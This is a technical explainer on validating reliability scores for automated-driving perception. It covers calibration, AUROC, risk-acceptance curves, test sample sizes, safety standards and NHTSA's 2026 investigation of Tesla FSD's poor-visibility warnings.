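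Weights inside a perception system can be useful without being probabilities. When two sensors estimate the same position with independent, unbiased errors, the best weights depend on the size of those errors. If the typical errors are 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the more precise sensor should get a weight of 0.9, but weights proportional to scores of 0.95 and 0.85 would give it only 0.53. In RCT-AD, every stored frame has a score between 0.85 and 1, so the weights in its final average differ by at most 18%. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the threshold and the replacement of weak frames.

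The system uses only cameras, and Dey and colleagues leave weighting between cameras, laser scanners and radar to future work. They also note that their test didn't vary the severity of bad conditions and that the car never acted on its planned paths, so the reported collision rates don't show what would happen on the road.

A developer would have to relate the five indicators to counted errors before using them in the cost rule. Platt scaling could turn the weighted sum into a probability, and a logistic regression could also set the weights. The indicators could instead serve as quality factors in an uncertainty wrapper.

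## Validating the scores for automated driving

The cost rule works only if an error probability of 0.01 near a school really means about one error in a hundred decisions there. To rely on the rule, a developer has to show four things, in this order:

1. The scores are calibrated within each situation, such as rain at night, and not only on average.
2. Within each situation, the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones.
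3. The scores fall when errors become more common in conditions that the calibration data left out.
4. A car that acts on the scores has fewer or milder collisions than the same car without them, and it doesn't slow down so often that nobody would use it.

Testing the car before testing the scores would be misleading, because a car that always drives very slowly has few collisions even if its scores are meaningless. Good scores also don't guarantee a safer car, because braking can itself cause a collision, and it changes what the camera sees next, so the new images differ from the recorded ones the developer used to test the scores.

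To test the scores in new conditions, the developer can calibrate on clear weather, rain and snow, test on fog, and then repeat this with each of the other conditions left out. Frames from the left-out condition must not influence any choice, including the choice of monitor or threshold. No method can guarantee calibration in a new condition, so a more realistic requirement is that the score may be too low there but must not overstate reliability by more than a fixed margin.

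### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. The system rejects the 200 predictions with the lowest scores, 70 of which are wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Risk (error rate of accepted predictions) | 30 / 800 | 3.75% |
| Missed failures (share of wrong predictions accepted) | 30 / 100 | 30% |
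| False alarms (share of right predictions rejected) | 130 / 900 | 14.4% |

Risk in this sense does not account for harm. A stricter threshold usually lowers both the risk and the acceptance rate, so researchers plot one against the other to show how much the acceptance rate falls with each reduction in errors.

Another common measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the share of false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues note that it equals the probability that the monitor scores a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a right one. The ranking probabilities in earlier sections are AUROC values.

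The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example with 2 errors in 100 clear frames and 20 in 100 foggy ones, dividing every error probability by ten leaves it unchanged:

| Error probability (clear / fog) | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.73 | Correct |
| 0.002 / 0.02 | 0.73 | Ten times too low |
| 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.50 | Correct on average |

With an error limit of 0.03, a car using the scores in the middle row would keep its speed in fog, although one prediction in five is wrong there. The AUROC of 0.73 also comes entirely from the difference between clear weather and fog. All fog frames have the same score, so the AUROC within fog is 0.5. A developer who reports only the pooled AUROC hasn't shown that the scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones within a situation.

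A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 95% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones. In 100,000 predictions, it catches 95 failures and raises 4,995 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are false. If its signal has a bell-shaped distribution of equal width for right and wrong predictions, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.99. Ferreira and colleagues therefore prefer the precision-recall curve when one outcome is much more common than the other.

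### From an acceptance rate to a safety requirement

Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, uses the curve of risk against acceptance rate to connect a network's accuracy with functional-safety requirements. His main example is a network that assigns a class to every pixel. A monitor measures how far the features of each pixel lie from the training data, and the system accepts the pixel if this distance is at most $\epsilon$. With $P_\epsilon$ for the predicted areas and $L_\epsilon$ for the labelled areas among the accepted pixels, the risk is

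$$\text{risk}(\epsilon)=1-\frac{|P_\epsilon\cap L_\epsilon|}{|P_\epsilon\cup L_\epsilon|}.$$

(The thesis leaves out the "1 −" in this version of the formula, although it is present in the version without a threshold.) Henriksson then states three example requirements:

- The overlap, which is one minus the risk, must be 95% for objects within 80 metres.
- The system must accept 50% of the samples within the ODD.
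- In 99% of sequences of ten frames, recorded at ten frames a second, the overlap must not fall below 80% in more than two frames.

On images from Cityscapes, the network had a risk of about 0.12 without the monitor, so it failed the overlap requirement. Rejecting about a quarter of the pixels roughly halved the risk. At an acceptance rate of 62%, the risk was 0.05, and the network met both the overlap and the acceptance requirements. The requirement on sequences couldn't be tested because the dataset has no labels for consecutive frames. If the required overlap had been 98%, no threshold would have reached it, and the developer would have had to renegotiate the requirement, train the network further or narrow the operational design domain.

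This gives safety engineers a requirement they can test and shows how many predictions the system must reject to meet it. The published example is optimistic, though, because its curve comes from the Cityscapes training images. On new streets, the network would probably make more errors and the monitor would have to reject more pixels.

An overall acceptance rate also does not show which pixels the system rejects. Pedestrians take up a small part of most images, so the system could reject every pedestrian and still accept more than half of the pixels. If a fifth of the samples are foggy, it could accept 60% of samples in clear weather and only 10% in fog and still reach 50% overall. A safer version would set both limits separately for each situation and for each type of object that matters.

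Henriksson's experiments also suggest how to compare monitors fairly. In an early study, he measured how many inputs a monitor had to reject before the network's accuracy returned to its level on familiar images. This put better networks at a disadvantage, because they had more accuracy to recover. He later used the same target accuracy for every network.

A developer has to repeat the validation after each change to the network. Monitors got better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images as the network became more accurate during training, but quickly got worse at this once the network began to memorize its training images. In the worst cases, the monitor could no longer distinguish familiar images from random noise. In some experiments, rejecting unfamiliar inputs increased the risk.

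### What each kind of test can hide

No single kind of test covers all four claims. The main kinds differ in whether the true answer is known, whether the images come from a real camera, and whether the car acts on the scores.

| Evidence | True answer | Images | Car acts on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled road data | From human labellers | Real | No |
| Artificial corruptions | From the original image | Real images, altered | No |
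| Controlled context changes | From the original object | Composites | No |
| Simulation | Exact | Rendered | Yes, in closed loop |
| Shadow mode | Mostly unknown at first | Real | No |

Labelled road data are the most direct evidence for calibration, because they are recorded with real cameras in real weather. But labellers can miss the same objects as the detector. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the labeller may not see that person either, so the miss goes uncounted. Checking the labels against a laser scanner or a second recording from closer up would reveal some of these cases.

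Differences in labelling can also look like a distribution shift. Henriksson tested networks on four driving datasets and found that inconsistent labels hurt the results more than differences in where or how the images were collected. If one company labels a cyclist and bicycle as one object and another labels them as two, a correct prediction can count as an error. A developer who moves to a new dataset has to check the labelling rules before attributing errors to driving conditions such as weather.

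With artificial corruptions, the developer can increase the fog in steps while the rest of the scene stays the same. This helps find the fog level at which a score begins to fail, but good results on one artificial fog don't show that the score is calibrated in real fog. The label can also become misleading at high severity, because it still lists a pedestrian the fog has completely hidden.

### Changing only the background

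Controlled context changes alter an object's surroundings but keep its appearance. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) made such changes to COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and tested five object detectors on the altered images. They moved, rotated and resized objects within their original scenes, or placed them on plain or natural backgrounds.

For the natural backgrounds, they used photographs with a single object and calculated how strongly the object's class $o$ goes with the new type of scene $c$:

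$$\text{NPMI}(o,c)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(o,c)}{p(o)\,p(c)}}{-\ln p(o,c)}.$$

The value is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance would predict. It approaches 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. For example, a boat has a high value with a harbour and a low one with a kitchen.

On the new natural backgrounds, missed objects increased by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, and false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The increases are relative, so a detector that missed 10% of the objects before a 227% increase would miss about 33% afterwards.

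Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that the detectors formed fewer usable candidate boxes. Most of the missed objects had not received a confidence just below the threshold. A test based only on boxes could therefore make a detector look more reliable in an unusual scene, where it draws fewer false boxes.

Average precision, the usual summary of a detector's performance, can also hide this change. On plain single-colour backgrounds, all five detectors drew at least 9% fewer boxes than on the original photographs, yet YOLO's average precision was about 5% higher.

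Detection performance was best at intermediate NPMI values and declined towards both ends, so it was also worse for objects in surroundings that were statistically very typical for them. A rising curve like SCUE's would fit this pattern badly if the distance varied along the same axis as NPMI.

The benchmark uses everyday photographs with objects pasted onto new backgrounds, so some of the misses may come from unnatural edges or lighting, although Zlotnikov and colleagues report a similar pattern in unaltered COCO photographs. The benchmark also doesn't include fog, darkness or a moving car. Zlotnikov and colleagues partly restored performance by training detectors on images with altered contexts. For detectors trained this way, the same alterations no longer test performance under an unseen shift.

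### Simulation and shadow mode

A simulator provides exact labels and lets the car respond to the scores, but many studies use one only to produce images. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, uses CARLA to test a monitor based on feature distance. Overall, the detector did worse on images further from the training data, and the monitor recognized animal pictures as unrelated to driving. The thesis includes no test on a real road. An overall correlation across driving scenes, heavy noise and animal pictures can come mainly from the extreme cases, so it doesn't show that distance predicts errors among ordinary street scenes.

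Closed-loop simulation tests the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation revealed several safety violations that tests on fixed data had missed. They recommend measuring both the added safety and the loss of availability, because a monitor that constantly stops the car is useless.

A car that drives more slowly tends to hit fewer things, so a reduction in collisions may have nothing to do with the quality of the scores. The developer should therefore run the same scenarios with a car that ignores the scores and with one that slows down equally often but at random times. Only a lower collision rate than that of the random version shows that the scores are useful for deciding when to slow down.

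Simulation can hide the difference between rendered and real images. A monitor may react strongly to simulated fog because the simulator draws it uniformly. Simulated traffic may also drive too cautiously, which would make sudden braking look safer than it is.

In shadow mode, the model runs in a car that a person or another system drives, and its output doesn't affect the car. The developer gets real images from many roads without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes. Henriksson suggests using a monitor in shadow mode to find inputs far from the training data, which can become new test cases. He also recommends evaluating such monitors on a large fleet.

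Frames selected in this way give a biased estimate of the error rate. Suppose a fleet records a million frames. The model gives 10,000 of them low scores and makes 1,000 errors on those, plus 990 errors on the other 990,000. If the developer labels only the low-scoring frames, the error rate appears to be 10%, although it is 0.2% overall. The developer also misses about half of the errors, and these are the most dangerous ones because the model was confident. The developer therefore has to label a random sample of the high-scoring frames too. Sampling one in 1,000 would give 990 frames and only about one error, so checking the calibration of high scores would require a much larger sample.

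Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the model had been in control. A careful driver slows down in fog, which gives the detector more time and sharper images than it would have if the model were driving faster.

### How many cases a test needs

If a test of $n$ independent cases produces no failure, the formula behind the wrapper's bounds gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. For 30,000 independent frames, this bound is about 0.01%.

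Frames from one clip are not independent, so they need the same correction as the 22 people in one foggy photograph. With clips of $m$ frames and a correlation of $\rho$ between the failures within a clip, $N$ frames are worth about $n_{\text{eff}}=N/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent cases. For 30,000 frames in 1,000 clips of 30, the results are:

| Correlation within a clip | Independent cases | 95% bound with no failure |
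|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 0.1 | 7,692 | 0.039% |
| 0.5 | 1,935 | 0.155% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ describes the precision of an average, so using it for a test without failures is an approximation, but a simple case shows that it is reasonable. Suppose failures occur only in a few bad clips, where each frame fails with a probability of one half. The correlation between frames in the same clip is then about 0.5. If none of the 1,000 tested clips is bad, then fewer than 0.3% of all clips are bad, and the failure rate is below 0.15%.

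A developer cannot measure the correlation from a test without failures. Unless other tests provide good evidence of it, the safe choice is to count each clip once and use the last row. Even that may overstate the amount of independent evidence, because ten clips from one foggy morning share the same fog, camera and road. Recording fewer frames from more drives is nearly always a better use of a labelling budget.

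A large test set can still be too small to check calibration, because each combination of situation and score band needs enough cases of its own. Suppose the stated error probability is 1% and the true rate is 2%. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 800 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifteen situations and five score bands make 75 groups, which need about 60,000 cases in total. If the stated rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, each group needs about 8,000 cases.

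The less often a model fails, the more predictions it takes to measure how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that catches all of 100 independent failures may still miss up to 3% in the long run. If one prediction in 500 fails, collecting 100 failures takes about 50,000 independent predictions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* shows what detection rate such a count supports. In its stop-sign example, the network misses about 200 signs in 100,000 images, and a monitor flags 85 of those misses. The observed detection rate is 42.5%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is about 30%.

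In the example, the probability of a missed sign without a warning must be below 0.2%, and use outside the scope already accounts for 0.05%. The upper bound on the network's own miss rate can be up to 0.15% without the monitor and 0.21% with it. The network would exceed both limits, because 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper bound of 0.26%. The calculation assumes that the car responds safely to every warning.

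The chance selection of test cases affects every measure calculated from them. If the foggy clips in a test set happen to be easy, the calibration, the AUROC and the missed-failure rate may all look better than they should. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies this problem for a score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. In its simulations, 95% intervals that treated the three measures as independent contained the true value between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. Repeatedly resampling the test cases, and recalculating all the measures each time, gave intervals that contained it 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. For driving data, the developer should resample whole clips or whole drives to keep related frames together.

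For the closed-loop claim, the cases are scenarios. To detect a drop in collisions from 2% of scenarios to 1%, again with 80% probability, the developer needs about 1,800 scenarios for each version of the car. This is easy in a simulator if the scenarios are hard enough to cause collisions that often. On real roads, serious collisions are far rarer. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, which is slightly below the US average, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

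### What standards ask for

The older standards for road vehicles don't fit neural networks well. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, grades each hazard by its severity, how often it can arise and how well a driver could control it. The grade determines which methods the developer should use to reduce the risk. Henriksson cites an analysis of the software part of the standard, which found that about two thirds of the methods for the highest grade either don't apply to machine learning or need changes. For example, deliberately corrupting a value is a useful test of ordinary code, but corrupting one of a network's millions of weights reveals little.

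ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't cope with glare. Its aim is to find unsafe scenarios, including unknown ones, and reduce the risk from them. Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard, 47 for finding weaknesses and foreseeable misuse and 56 for verifying the system and evaluating the remaining risk. He criticizes it for not explaining how to evaluate a safety measure for a neural network.

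Later and related documents fill some of the gaps. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety arguments for AI in road vehicles, including the AI's behaviour in operation. UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product and indicators of whether its claims still hold in use. The difference between stated and observed error rates could be one such indicator. ISO 34503 provides a common way to describe the ODD, and a monitor needs such a description to detect that the car has left the ODD. DIN SPEC 92005 provides terms and guidance for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. None of these documents appears to set a numerical pass mark for a reliability score, such as a maximum calibration error.

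The UN rules set more numerical requirements, but these apply to the vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), on automated lane keeping, requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensor range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing over to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, the original maximum speed for these systems, the car travels 167 metres in that time. A warning is therefore useful only if it comes while the perception system can still work reliably for another 167 metres. The UN has since prepared a broader regulation for automated driving that relies on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service.

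Numerical targets for a perception component usually have to come from the target for the whole vehicle. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that safety standards set failure targets for complete functions, such as collision avoidance, but not for software. Ordinary software always gives the same output for the same input, so the standards treat its faults as mistakes to remove and don't assign them a probability. Some of these faults will always remain in a neural network, so the paper proposes estimating how often inputs on the road will trigger them.

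### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is evaluating such a monitor after crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. FSD relies only on cameras and needs constant supervision by the driver. The monitor is a separate function that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and then warn the driver.

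NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD system in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it closed that stage and opened an engineering analysis to assess whether FSD can detect the degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*).

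NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing document for the preliminary stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert that their performance had deteriorated until immediately before the crash, or both. The review of Tesla's responses also found other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

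Other statements in the document are weaker. NHTSA writes that the available data "raise concerns" that FSD fails to detect degraded visibility or to warn drivers appropriately. This is a suspicion about the system in general, and NHTSA still called it an alleged defect in July 2026. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Tesla itself estimated that an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes, which doesn't mean the update would have prevented them. In March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

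Nine crashes can show that a monitor failed in particular cases, but they can't show how often it fails. That would require the number of times FSD met poor visibility and the number of times it gave a timely warning. In a letter to Tesla of 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asked for much of the missing information:

- the number of correct detections, missed detections, false alarms and correct non-alarms for two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds
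- how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust
- the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to its detection, to the alert and to the system switching off
- the monthly mileage in each driving mode
- changes since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether they led to more missed detections.

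How quickly the monitor detects a shift matters as much as how many affected frames it catches. Suppose a dust cloud lasts 20 seconds and the monitor needs one second to recognize it. The monitor catches 95% of the dusty frames, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres before the alert begins, and the driver then needs time to react.

NHTSA also asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor won't help if the driver doesn't notice the warning. In the letter, NHTSA requests the confidence value at which each alert appears, but not evidence that this value matches an observed frequency of failures. With the raw counts, NHTSA could calculate the missed-failure and false-alarm rates at Tesla's chosen thresholds, but it would need the outcomes at each level of confidence to check whether the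 confidence values are calibrated.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. A Vietnamese news report from mid-September, Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, still described the investigation as an engineering analysis, the stage before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall.
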